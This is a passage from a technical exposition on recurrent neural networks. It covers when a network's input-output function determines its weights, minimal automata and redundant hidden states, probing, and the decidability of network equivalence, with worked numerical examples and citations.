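This argument doesn't need controllability. It also implies that if two networks satisfy the conditions on input and readout weights, and agree on all real-valued sequences of length two, they agree on sequences of every length.

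### Unknown initial states

In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag allow any initial state and count Ch₀ as the first output. They keep the condition on input weights but replace the other two conditions with observability, which means that no two initial states give the same outputs for every input sequence. Two networks that meet these conditions have the same input-output map exactly when a single signed permutation maps one network's weights and initial state to the other's.

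A tanh network that satisfies the condition on input weights is observable if it passes two tests. First, every unit must influence the output, either directly or through other units. One can check this by starting with the units that have a readout weight, then repeatedly adding the units that feed into them until nothing changes. Second, no nonzero vector x may satisfy both Wx = 0 and Cx = 0. If such a vector existed, adding it to the initial state would change neither the first output nor any later hidden state.

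A tanh network can be observable even if the linear network with the same weights is not. For example, a network might have two units with input weights 1 and 2, readout weights of 1, and a recurrent weight of 0.5 from each unit to itself. In the linear version, the initial states (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) always give the same outputs, because 0.5 and −0.5 shrink at the same rate and cancel in the sum. With tanh, the two states still give the same output when the next input is 0. When the next input is 1, the output is tanh(1) + tanh(2) = 1.726 from the first state and tanh(1.25) + tanh(1.75) = 1.790 from the second. The input moves the two units to parts of the tanh curve with different slopes, so the differences of 0.25 and −0.25 inside the tanh no longer cancel in the output.

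Observability is also necessary in this setting. If two initial states of a network are indistinguishable, the network computes the same input-output map from either one. No signed permutation turns one version into the other, because only the identity leaves B unchanged.

Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Recurrent neural networks coupled with linear systems*, extend the observability test to networks that contain both tanh units and linear units. If the two groups do not interact, the whole network is observable exactly when each group is observable by itself. Two linear groups, however, can each be observable when the whole network is not. For example, two separate linear units with the same recurrent weight and the same readout weight are each observable, but the output depends only on the sum of their states. In a mixed network, any invertible matrix can transform the linear units without changing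 the input-output function, but the tanh units allow only signed permutations.

### The smallest network with a given function

Albertini and Dai Pra call a tanh network minimal if no network in their class with the same input-output map has fewer units. For networks that meet the condition on input weights, minimality requires only that every unit can influence the output. Their example of a minimal network that is not identifiable has two units and no recurrent weights. With input weights 1 and 2 and readout weights of 1, it outputs tanh(u) + tanh(2u), which no one-unit tanh network can compute. But the initial states (0, 0) and (1, −1) give the same outputs, so the map does not determine the initial state. If the initial state must be zero, this ambiguity disappears.

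Minimality also depends on the class of systems, as the same network shows. After the first step, its hidden state is always (tanh(u), tanh(2u)), so it stays on a curve in the plane. A different kind of system could store only u and compute tanh(u) + tanh(2u) in its readout. Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Forward Accessibility for Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that a similar reduction is possible whenever the columns of W and B together fail to span the n-dimensional space. The smaller system stores the values before tanh is applied, so it is no longer a tanh network of the original form. The uniqueness theorem therefore does not prevent a different architecture from computing the same function with a different hidden state.

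*Identifiability of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Al-Falou and Trummer, 2003) studies Elman networks, which feed their hidden layer back into itself at the next step. For a large set of these networks, the paper determines which minimal systems have the same input-output behavior.

Defourneau and Petreczky (2019), in *Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems*, give sufficient conditions for a continuous-time network to have the fewest possible units, without requiring Albertini and Sontag's condition on the input weights. They assume that the input takes only finitely many values. For each unit and each input value, they add a variable that stores the corresponding value of tanh. Because the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², a polynomial in tanh, the network then becomes a system of polynomial differential equations. With ten units and three input values, the system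 has 40 variables, the original ten plus 30 new ones.

They then count how many algebraically independent quantities the output and its derivatives contain. If this number equals the number of variables in the polynomial system, the original network is minimal. The polynomial system usually contains redundant variables even when the network does not, so they also give a test based on a smaller auxiliary system.

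Their results do not show that the function determines the weights. The input takes finitely many values, but in continuous time each value can last for any length of time, so there is still a continuum of input signals, unlike in a discrete-time network that reads tokens.

### What happens when the conditions fail

**Duplicated units.** When two copies replace the single unit in the first tanh example, their input weights are equal, so the theorem does not apply. As described earlier, the two recurrent weights into each copy can be any pair that sums to the original 0.5. The two readout weights can be any pair that sums to the original 2, such as 5 and −3. Each of these three pairs has one free parameter, so a three-dimensional family of weights computes the same function. A unit with input weight −1 can replace a copy if the signs of its other weights change to match.

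Two units can have equal input weights without being redundant. For example, two tanh units with input weight 1 but self-recurrent weights of 0.9 and 0.5 respond identically to the first input and differently to the second. The condition on input weights therefore excludes some networks whose input-output function may still determine their weights.

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) describes all the redundancies in feed-forward networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. A network has a redundant unit exactly when some unit has no outgoing weight, some unit is constant because it has no incoming weight, or two units have equal or opposite incoming weights and biases. Any two parameter settings that give such a network the same function are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function never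 changes. For example, an unused unit can copy another unit's incoming weights and then gradually take over its outgoing weight. This leaves the original unit unused, and repeating the process can reorder the whole layer. If half the units are enough to compute the function, seven segments are enough to connect any two settings.

In networks without redundant units, the weight settings that produce the same function are isolated from one another. Randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing a redundant network, but Farrugia-Roberts notes that training does not choose weights at random and may favor these simpler solutions.

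A unit with no readout weight and no outgoing connections to other units never affects the output, so its input weight, bias and incoming recurrent weights can take any values. In a ten-unit network with one input, that makes 12 free parameters: one input weight, one bias and ten recurrent weights, including the unit's connection to itself. The theorem applies to the smaller network left after deleting the unit if that network's weights meet the conditions.

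Albertini and Dai Pra give an example with the polynomial activation σ(x) = x³. Its two units have input weights 1 and 2, self-recurrent weights 4 and 1, and readout weights −8 and 1. These weights meet all three of the theorem's conditions. If the first unit has the value a and the second has the value 8a, then after an input u their values are (4a + u)³ and (8a + 2u)³. The second is again 8 times the first, so the output stays zero. Multiplying both readout weights by any nonzero number gives another network with the same function.

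**Rectified linear units.** In rectified linear networks, max(0, αx) = α max(0, x) for any positive α, so multiplying all the weights into a unit by α and dividing all the weights out of it by α preserves the function. The unit's recurrent weight to itself stays the same because it is both multiplied and divided by α. For example, one unit with recurrent weight 0.5, input weight 1 and readout weight 2 has hidden states 1 and 0.5 on the inputs 1 and 0. With α = 4, the input weight becomes 4, the readout weight becomes 0.5 and the hidden states become 4 and 2, but the outputs are still 2 and 1. A network with n units has n such factors, so a continuum of weights gives the same function, though with less freedom than the n² entries of T allow in a linear network.

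Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic balancing*, prove this for recurrent networks in continuous time and use rescaling to make networks less sensitive to noise. Rescaling keeps the noise-free outputs the same but changes how much a disturbance in one unit affects the others, so the input-output map does not determine how well a rectified linear network tolerates internal noise. Suppose two units are always active, with recurrent weights of 2 in one direction and 0.125 in the other. Rescaling can make both weights 0.5. The sum of their squares, which is the part of the sensitivity that depends on the scaling, then falls from 4.02 to 0.5.

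The proof shows that rescaling preserves the map, but not that rescaling and reordering are the only changes that do. Grillo and Montúfar's feed-forward counterexample suggests there may be others.

### Gated networks

Gated networks learn how much of the hidden state to replace at each step. A common type is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU:

zₜ = s(W_z hₜ₋₁ + B_z uₜ + b_z)

rₜ = s(W_r hₜ₋₁ + B_r uₜ + b_r)

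gₜ = tanh(W(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + B uₜ + b)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ gₜ

Here s is the logistic function, which takes values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The update gate z controls how much of each unit's value the network replaces with the candidate g. The reset gate r controls how much of the old state enters the candidate.

A GRU has the same sign-flip symmetry as a tanh network. Let S be a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, and let the new hidden state be Sh. Replace W_z and W_r with W_zS and W_rS. Since S² is the identity, W_zS(Sh) = W_zh, so the gates keep their original values. Next, replace W, B and b with SWS, SB and Sb. The reset gate multiplies each entry separately, so r ⊙ (Sh) = S(r ⊙ h), and the input to tanh changes from x to Sx. Because tanh is odd, the candidate becomes Sg. The new hidden state is then

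(1 − z) ⊙ Sh + z ⊙ Sg = S((1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ g),

so the relation continues at the next step. Replacing the readout C with CS restores the original outputs. The initial state must change from h₀ to Sh₀, which makes no difference if it is zero.

Reordering the units, along with their gates, also preserves the function. A GRU with n units therefore has the same 2ⁿ × n! signed permutations as a tanh network. The gates have no sign flip of their own, because the logistic function s satisfies s(−x) = 1 − s(x) and so is not odd.

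None of the uniqueness theorems above proves the converse for GRUs. Albertini and Sontag allow each unit to keep a fixed multiple of its previous value, but in a GRU this multiple depends on the input and the hidden state. A converse theorem would also need new conditions. For example, if a unit's column of W is zero, its state does not enter any candidate, so its reset gate has no effect and all the weights into that gate can take any value. This can happen even if the unit has a nonzero readout weight and affects the output.

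### What the theorem implies for trained networks

Two tanh networks that meet the theorem's conditions cannot compute the same function on all real inputs by different mechanisms. For instance, if their recurrent matrices have different eigenvalues, no signed permutation turns one matrix into the other, so the networks' outputs must differ on some sequence. By the shorter argument above, they differ on some sequence of length two.

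For sequences of a fixed length, the outputs of a tanh network are analytic functions of the inputs, so two networks that agree on any open interval of input values, however short, agree for all real inputs. The agreement must be exact, and a finite set of inputs is not enough.

The following two networks meet all the theorem's conditions. In both, the only recurrent connection runs from unit 1 to unit 2. The weight 0.790 is tanh(1)/tanh(2) rounded to three decimals.

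| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 1 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 |
| Recurrent weight from unit 1 to unit 2 | 1 | 0.790 |
| Readout weights | 1 and 1 | 0.790 and 1 |
| Unit 1 after the input 1 | 0.762 | 0.964 |
| Output after the inputs 1, −1 | −0.506 | −0.506 |
| Output after the input 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.847 |

If every input is −1, 0 or 1, the value of unit 1 is 0.762 times the latest input in network P and 0.964 times the latest input in network Q. The weights out of unit 1 compensate for this difference, so unit 2 is the same in both networks, and their outputs agree on every sequence of these three inputs. The input weight of unit 1 could be any other positive number b if both weights out of the unit were tanh(1)/tanh(b). This gives a continuum of networks with the same outputs on these sequences, although no two of them agree on all real inputs.

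The proof fails here because linear independence depends on having enough different inputs. If there are K possible tokens, a unit's first response is a list of K numbers, one for each token. More than K such lists are always linearly dependent, so the units' contributions can cancel or replace one another. With two tokens, each list has only two entries, but comparing two five-unit networks involves up to ten lists. Longer sequences provide more equations, but networks P and Q show that even all of them may not determine the weights. Representing each token by a vector of real numbers does not help, because the network still receives only K different vectors.

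Approximate agreement also leaves the weights undetermined, even when the inputs are real numbers. For example, suppose two one-unit tanh networks both have recurrent weight 0.5, but one has input weight 0.01 and readout weight 200, while the other has input weight 0.02 and readout weight 100. If the first input is 1, their first outputs are 1.9999 and 1.9997. For inputs between −1 and 1, the outputs never differ by more than about 0.003, although the hidden states differ by a factor of about two. Dividing both input weights by 10 and multiplying both readout weights by 10 makes the output difference about 100 times smaller.

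These networks use only the part of tanh near zero, where it is almost linear. With small input weights and large readout weights, a tanh network can approximate any linear network as closely as desired on bounded input sequences of limited length. Within any fixed tolerance, tanh networks can therefore have the same freedom to change basis as linear networks.

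## Which differences between hidden states the function requires

When the inputs come from a finite set of tokens, the input-output function of a tanh network may not determine its weights. The function still requires some hidden states to differ in every network that computes it. Two input histories must lead to different hidden states if the same later inputs produce different outputs after them.

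### Equivalent histories

A history is the sequence of inputs that a network has received so far. Let f(u) be the output at the last step of the history u, or the readout of the initial state if u is empty. Two histories u and v are equivalent for f if every continuation w gives the same output after both:

f(uw) = f(vw) for every w, including the empty sequence.

For example, suppose the output is +1 after an even number of 1s and −1 after an odd number. The histories 11 and 0 are equivalent, because both have an even number of 1s and any continuation adds the same number to each. The histories 1 and 0 are not equivalent, since their outputs already differ. Histories with the same current output can also fail to be equivalent. If a function outputs the input from two steps earlier, the histories 10 and 00 have the same current output but different next outputs.

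In any network that computes f, histories that are not equivalent lead to different hidden states. To prove this, suppose u and v lead to the same hidden state. The next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next input, so any continuation produces the same hidden states after u as after v. The outputs are then the same too, so u and v are equivalent.

This rule works in one direction only. Equivalent histories may lead to the same hidden state or to different ones.

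The proof does not use tanh or any other detail of the update, so it also applies to gated networks. But it does require the hidden state to include everything the network carries forward. In Rochau's layers with prefix-dependent weights, the weights also carry information about the past. Such a layer could compute the even-or-odd function with a hidden state that is always 1, if its readout weight changed sign at every input of 1.

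### The minimal automaton

If the inputs come from a finite alphabet, the classes of equivalent histories can serve as the states of a machine. The machine starts in the class of the empty history. In the class of u, it outputs f(u), and the input a moves it to the class of ua. The result is the same whichever member of a class we use. If u and v are equivalent, so are ua and va, because following ua with w is the same as following u with aw.

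This machine is the minimal automaton. No network that computes f can have fewer reachable states, because each class needs at least one. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a machine with finitely many states can compute f exactly when the number of classes is finite. Nerode (1958), in *Linear automaton transformations*, used a more involved kind of automaton, and Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, simplified the theorem for automata that answer yes or no. They also proved a theorem by Myhill, which uses a relation that allows extra inputs before a history as well as after it. For an automaton with r states, Myhill's relation can have up to rʳ classes, while Nerode's has at most r. Only continuations matter for hidden states, because the network always starts from the same initial state.

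Any network that computes f has a map from its reachable states onto the states of the minimal automaton. The map sends each reachable state to the class of the histories that lead there, which all belong to one class by the rule above. Applying an input and then the map gives the same result as applying the map and then the input. If the network has only as many reachable states as there are classes, the map is one-to-one, and the network is the minimal automaton with different names for its states.

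Rabin and Scott give the example of a function that outputs yes for only one sequence. It has one class for each initial segment of that sequence and one more for all other histories. For the sequence 101, the classes are the empty history, 1, 10, 101 and everything else, so any network that computes this function needs at least five hidden states. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) uses a looser definition of equivalence that requires fewer states, because it allows two histories to disagree on finitely many continuations. Under this definition, all histories are equivalent for this function, because each has at most one continuation that completes 101.

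Some functions have infinitely many classes. Rabin and Scott consider the sequences made of n zeros, a 1 and n more zeros. The continuation 1000 completes such a sequence after three zeros but not after any other number. Each number of zeros therefore needs its own hidden state. Real-valued units could provide infinitely many hidden states, but a computer stores each unit with a fixed number of bits. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes that a recurrent network with D units and k bits per unit is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. Ten units with 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰ states, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Every such network has a minimal automaton, but it may be far too large to write down.

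The requirement for different hidden states applies only to networks that compute f exactly. A network with near-perfect accuracy can have far fewer hidden states, as *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows with a version of Connect Four. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a model predicts legal moves. The number of disks in each column determines which continuations are legal, so a board with 1,000 rows has about 10²¹ classes. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 needs only one hidden state, yet it predicts a legal move for more than 99% of boards.

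Vafa and colleagues also show two boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation that is legal on one board but not the other has four moves, but some continuations stay legal on both until the 30th move. In random automata, by contrast, short continuations are enough to distinguish states. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) shows that the length needed to distinguish the classes an automaton keeps returning to grows logarithmically.

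### Parity with two states and with four

Two small networks compute parity, the even-or-odd function described above. The sign network stores a number s, which starts at 1 and changes sign whenever the input is 1. Its output is s. The circle network stores a point (x, y), which starts at (1, 0) and makes a quarter turn around the origin whenever the input is 1. Its output is x² − y². An input of 0 leaves both hidden states unchanged.

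| Number of 1s so far | Sign network, s | Circle network, (x, y) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The sign network has two reachable states, the minimum for parity, and the circle network has four. The map from the circle network onto the minimal automaton merges (1, 0) with (−1, 0), and (0, 1) with (0, −1).

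A probe is a function, usually a simple one, that researchers fit to predict some property from a hidden state. A simple probe can recover the number of 1s modulo 4 from the circle network's hidden state, because each remainder has its own point. The probe computes the four scores x, y, −x and −y and chooses the largest. No probe, however complex, can do this for the sign network, because s is 1 both after no 1s and after two.

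The circle network's hidden state does keep a count modulo 4, as the probe indicates, and an accurate step-by-step account of the network would include this. But parity does not require such a count, since the sign network computes parity without one. Even in the circle network, the difference between a count of 0 and a count of 2 never affects the output. The states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are indistinguishable, so replacing one with the other in an interchange intervention would change no later output.

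The unnecessary part of a hidden state can contain any information about past inputs. Suppose the sign network also stores a number r, which starts at 0 and becomes (r + 1 + input)/3 at each step, while the output is still s. The base-3 digits of r list the whole history in reverse, with 1 for an input of 0 and 2 for an input of 1. After the history 10, for example, r is 5/9, or 0.12 in base 3. With unlimited precision, a suitable probe could recover any property of the history from r, but the network would still output only parity.

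### Redundant states in trained networks

Trained networks also keep unnecessary distinctions between hidden states. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 rectified linear units on the parity of all binary sequences up to length 10. At each stage of training, they extracted an automaton by treating each distinct hidden state as a state and recording which state each input led to.

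The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate state for every training sequence. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually only finitely many remained, and the network generalized to sequences of any length. In one test, a network trained on short sequences still worked on sequences of length 10,000.

The final automaton had far more than two states, but Hopcroft's algorithm, which merges states with the same future outputs, reduced it to the two-state automaton for parity. During training, 103,460 pairs of hidden states had merged, and every pair came from equivalent histories.

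van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. If two histories have the same target output and one already produces it, moving the other's hidden state closer can reduce the error. Their simplified model of this effect predicts that two histories merge only if they have the same target outputs on every continuation in the training data and

C < N Gⁿ⁻ᵐ.

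Here N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest one and m is the length of the shorter history. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. G measures how much the initial recurrent weights shrink the distances between hidden states at each step, and is less than 1. The right side therefore grows with m, so long histories can merge while short ones stay separate.

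In the experiments, the hidden states of equivalent histories merged only above a certain history length. Some longer equivalent histories also kept separate states, perhaps because those states never came close to each other during training. The results were similar with tanh units and on tasks defined by random automata. A network can generalize perfectly with many redundant states left, because perfect generalization requires only that enough states merge for the automaton to become finite.

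*Non-Commutative Lie-Algebraic State-Space Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which all 1,024 binary sequences of length 10 lead to different hidden states, although parity divides them into only two classes. The closest two states with the same parity are about 0.0026 apart.

### Reducing a network with continuous hidden states

Grigoryeva and Ortega prove a counterpart of the minimal automaton for nonlinear networks with real-valued inputs. As in the linear case, they discard unreachable hidden states and merge indistinguishable ones. If the original network has update F and readout h, and [x] is the merged state that contains x, the new network is

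next state = [F(x, u)], output = h(x).

Merging indistinguishable states produces a minimal, or canonical, network with the same input-output function. For example, suppose a network stores its latest input and outputs its square. The states 2 and −2 are indistinguishable, as are all other pairs of opposite numbers. After merging them, the network only has to store the absolute value of the input.

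Grigoryeva and Ortega consider input histories that reach back indefinitely, so there is no initial state. They need to assume the echo state property, which means that each infinite history is compatible with exactly one sequence of hidden states. They also need to assume input forgetting, which means that if two different histories are followed by the same inputs, their outputs approach each other.

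The sign network violates both assumptions. If every past input was 0, s could have been 1 throughout or −1 throughout. If two histories have opposite outputs, appending the same inputs to both never brings the outputs closer. An older theorem, which Grigoryeva and Ortega extend, gives canonical networks for systems with a fixed initial state, so it covers parity.

Old differences in input can still matter to the exact function even when a network gradually forgets its inputs. In a linear one-unit network with recurrent weight 0.5 and input and readout weights of 1, an input of 1 still contributes about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to the output after 100 steps. Two histories that differ only in that input are not equivalent, so they need different hidden states, even though no practical measurement of the output could reveal the difference.

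The canonical network is unique up to isomorphism. Two networks with updates F₁ and F₂ and readouts h₁ and h₂ are isomorphic if a one-to-one map φ between their full sets of states satisfies

φ(F₁(x, u)) = F₂(φ(x), u) and h₁(x) = h₂(φ(x)).

Grigoryeva and Ortega also construct a canonical network directly from the function. Its states are the classes of equivalent histories. Reducing any suitable network that computes the same function gives a network isomorphic to this one.

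Isomorphism preserves much less than a change of basis. The map φ need not be linear or even continuous, because the theorem assumes no structure on the set of states. In the squaring example, the network could store either the input's absolute value or its square. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 produce evenly spaced states in the first case but not in the second. Even the number of dimensions can differ without further conditions, because a plane has as many points as a line. Minimal linear networks differ only by an invertible matrix because their updates and readouts must also be linear. Similarly, the tanh uniqueness theorem requires both networks to have the tanh form, and merging states need not preserve that form.

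### What a network represents

Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, come close to the view that the minimal states are what a network really represents. They study networks that, after their outputs are rounded to symbols, exactly mimic a finite machine with no redundant states. Merging the equivalent hidden states that such a network can reach gives a machine isomorphic to the original. Each state of the machine corresponds to a set of hidden states, which Tiňo and colleagues say all "code the same information".

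In the circle network, the hidden states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both indicate an even count, so they contain the same information about future outputs but different information about the past. If the readout is changed to x, the first coordinate of the hidden state, the circle network outputs 1, 0, −1 and 0 as the count goes from 0 to 3. No new readout can make the sign network do this, because it has the same hidden state after zero 1s and after two. Two networks with the same function can therefore differ in which new functions they can compute when only the readout changes.

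The minimal automaton also leaves out the geometry of the hidden states. The sign network could store 0.001 and −0.001 instead of 1 and −1, and multiply by 1,000 in the readout. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) examines a long-standing hypothesis that hidden states form clusters when networks learn tasks that a finite automaton can perform. The function does not require such clusters to match the minimal states. In the circle network, the two even states are 2 apart, but each is only 1.41 from either odd state, so grouping nearby points would put even and odd states together before it joined the two even ones.

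A linear probe cannot read parity from the circle network. It computes ax + by + c and predicts "even" if the result is positive and "odd" if it is negative. The results average to c over the two even states and also over the two odd states, so c would have to be both positive and negative for the probe to classify all four correctly. The best linear probe gets three of the four right. The earlier probe for the count modulo 4 succeeds because it takes the largest of four linear scores, which is a nonlinear step. A linear probe can use x + y to separate counts of 0 and 1 from counts of 2 and 3, although parity does not require this distinction.

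If the readout is linear, a linear probe can always read the current output, but it may not be able to read information needed for later outputs. Suppose the circle network has a third number in its hidden state, where it stores the previous value of x² − y², and outputs that number. The readout is now linear, and the output is parity delayed by one step. The next output depends on the current parity, which a linear probe still cannot read, because the averaging argument above applies to the states that share the same third number.

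A probe can also successfully read a state from a model whose function does not match that state. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, which are not recurrent, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' internal states appeared to encode the current location, and nearly all of the turns they predicted were legal.

Vafa and colleagues then used the Myhill-Nerode theorem to design two tests that compare only outputs. One checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection. The other checks whether it allows different continuations after routes to different intersections, and whether these match the real streets. The tests showed that the models were far from recovering the street map. A map reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations, and the models' route planning broke down when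 the researchers introduced detours.

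## Deciding whether two networks agree on every input

Vafa and colleagues compare outputs on a sample of routes, so their tests can reveal a difference between a model and a street map but cannot rule one out. For some kinds of network, a finite number of comparisons can prove agreement on every input, but for others no algorithm can decide in every case whether two networks agree.

### Linear networks

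Two linear networks with n₁ and n₂ units, both starting at zero, compute the same function exactly when their first n₁ + n₂ Markov parameters agree. To see why, we can treat the difference between their outputs on the same input as the output of one linear network with N = n₁ + n₂ units. Its recurrent matrix A has the two networks' recurrent matrices as diagonal blocks, its input matrix B stacks their input weights, and its readout is C = (C₁, −C₂). Each of its Markov parameters CAᵏB is the difference between the corresponding parameters of the two networks.

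By the Cayley-Hamilton theorem, Aᴺ is a weighted sum of I, A, …, Aᴺ⁻¹. Multiplying by C on the left and B on the right shows that CAᴺB is the same weighted sum of CB, CAB, …, CAᴺ⁻¹B. If these N parameters are all zero, then CAᴺB is zero and, by repeating the argument, so is every later parameter.

Fewer comparisons may not be enough. The two-unit linear networks described earlier have Markov parameters 2, 1.4, 1.06 and so on. A one-unit network with recurrent weight 0.7, input weight 1 and readout weight 2 has parameters 2, 1.4, 0.98 and so on, which first differ at the third. With one input, a 1 followed by N − 1 zeros produces all N parameters, so comparing the outputs on that single sequence is enough to determine whether the networks agree on every real-valued sequence, whatever its length.

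A similar test works when each input symbol has its own recurrent matrix. In a weighted automaton, as Marzouk defines it, reading a symbol multiplies the state vector by that symbol's matrix, and the readout is linear. A state-space layer has this form if its weights depend only on the current token and its readout is fixed. Adding a state coordinate that always equals 1 allows the matrices to include the layer's input term.

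The algorithm for comparing two weighted automata combines them as before and starts a list with the combined initial state. It multiplies each vector on the list by every symbol's matrix, and adds the result if it is not a weighted sum of vectors already there. The list never has more than N vectors, and every reachable state is a weighted sum of them. The automata are therefore equivalent exactly when the combined readout is zero for every vector on the list. With ten symbols and N = 20, this takes at most 200 multiplications, although there are 10¹⁹ sequences of length 19.

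Tzeng proved that equivalence of probabilistic automata can be tested in polynomial time, and *Equivalence of Deterministic Weighted Real-time One-Counter Automata* (2024) notes that the proof extends to weighted automata. As with linear networks, equivalent automata can have different state vectors. According to *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (2013), minimal weighted automata are unique only up to a change of basis.

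### Finite automata

If two finite automata with n₁ and n₂ states are not equivalent, they give different outputs on some sequence of at most n₁ + n₂ − 2 symbols. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) gives a short proof for two states of one automaton, which also applies to two automata if we treat them as one with n₁ + n₂ states.

Two states are in the same group at step i if they give the same outputs on all sequences of up to i further symbols. At i = 0 there are at least two groups, unless every state has the same output. Increasing i can only split groups. Once an increase splits no group, later increases won't either. To see why, suppose the increase from i to i + 1 splits no group, and some sequence of length i + 2 distinguishes two states. After the first symbol, the remaining i + 1 symbols distinguish the states' successors. Because the increase to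 i + 1 split no group, some sequence of length i or less also distinguishes the successors. Putting the first symbol back in front gives a sequence of length i + 1 or less that distinguishes the original states, so they were already in different groups. With n states there can be at most n groups, so splitting that starts from at least two groups can continue for at most n − 2 steps.

The bound is the best possible. *Minimal DFAs Witnessing Language Inequivalence* gives an example of two automata, one with four states and one with five, whose shortest distinguishing sequence has seven symbols.

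Checking every sequence up to the bound would take too long for large automata, but Hopcroft and Karp's merging algorithm avoids this. It starts by putting the two initial states in one set. For each pair of states it merges, it finds the two states' successors under each symbol. If the two successors are in different sets, it merges those sets and adds the new pair to its list of pairs to process. The automata are equivalent exactly when no final set contains states with different outputs. *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009) shows that the running time is almost proportional to the total number of states for a fixed alphabet. For two 100-state automata with binary inputs, the algorithm makes at most 199 merges, whereas there are about 4 × 10⁵⁹ sequences of length 198.

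The sign and circle networks for parity are a small example. The algorithm first merges their initial states, 1 and (1, 0). An input of 1 leads to −1 and (0, 1), which the algorithm also merges. Another 1 leads to 1 and (−1, 0), and a third to −1 and (0, −1), so merging these pairs adds one state to each set. A fourth 1 leads back to 1 and (1, 0), which are already in the same set. An input of 0 never leads to a new pair. All the states in one set output 1 and all those in the other output −1, so the two networks agree on every binary sequence.

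### Rectified linear networks

If two tanh networks meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, we can tell whether they agree on all real inputs by matching their units' weights. But Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) proved in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* that equivalence is undecidable for rectified linear networks that read tokens and have rational weights of unlimited precision. This means no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of such networks.

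Their networks are language models that read one token at each step and assign a probability to each possible next token, including a marker that ends the string. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens and the end marker. Two networks are equivalent if they give every string the same probability.

The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given Turing machine, a simple computer with an unlimited tape, ever stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this for every machine. Chen and colleagues turn any Turing machine into a pair of networks that are equivalent exactly when the machine never halts:

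1. Build a network that simulates the machine, using units that clip their values to the range from 0 to 1. Siegelmann and Sontag had shown how to do this. The alphabet has only one letter, a, so each input just advances the simulation. One unit stays at 0 forever if the machine never halts. If the machine halts after T steps, that unit is 1 at step T and 0 at every other step.
2. Replace each clipped unit with two rectified linear units, since clipping x gives the same value as max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). The difference between two units now indicates whether the machine has just halted.
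3. Give the letter a a score of 0, and use this difference as the score of the end marker. The softmax function converts scores to probabilities. Both probabilities are 1/2 while the difference is 0, but at step T they become 0.27 for a and 0.73 for the end marker.
4. Compare this network with one that always assigns 1/2 to both.

If the machine never halts, the two networks give every string the same probability. If it halts after T steps, they differ on the string of T a's and on every longer string. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem.

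The simulation needs unlimited memory, which the network gets from the digits of its hidden state. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) explain in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a single unit can store a stack of symbols as a fraction in base 4. For example, if the digits 1 and 3 represent two symbols, a stack with 3 on top of 1 is x = 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Clipping 4x − 2 to the range from 0 to 1 gives 1 if the top digit is 3 and 0 if it is 1. Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting the top digit removes the top symbol. Two such stacks can replace the tape, one for the symbols on each side of the machine's current position.

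The formula n₁ + n₂ − 2 gives a sufficient test length for finite automata, but no computable formula does so for these recurrent networks. For the networks in the proof, such a formula would bound T, and we could solve the halting problem by running the machine for that many steps. Chen and colleagues also show that no algorithm can decide whether a smaller network computes the same function. A network with no hidden units can only give constant probabilities, so it can replace the simulating network exactly when the machine never halts.

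In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) proves that a related problem is undecidable, namely whether any string brings a rectified linear network's output above a threshold. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which move between states at random. The network's units hold the probabilities of the automaton's states. Each symbol needs its own transition probabilities, but the network has only one recurrent matrix, so Bollig gives every state a separate unit for each symbol. Every unit has a bias of −1, and the input adds 1 only to the units for the current symbol, so max(0, x) sets all the others to zero.

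The readout can then compute p, the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state. Tzeng's test can decide whether two such networks have the same p on every input. But no algorithm can decide whether p ever exceeds 1/8. Equivalence therefore becomes undecidable when a single rectified linear unit is added after the readout, because a network that outputs max(0, p − 1/8) is equivalent to one that always outputs zero exactly when p never exceeds 1/8.

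### Comparing a network with an automaton

Marzouk and de la Higuera show that equivalence remains undecidable even between a rectified linear network and a probabilistic automaton with one state. At each step, the automaton either emits the symbol a or stops, each with probability 1/2. It gives strings the same probabilities as the constant network in Chen and colleagues' proof, so the same argument applies. No algorithm can therefore compute a distance function between such networks and automata, because any such function is zero exactly when the two are equivalent.

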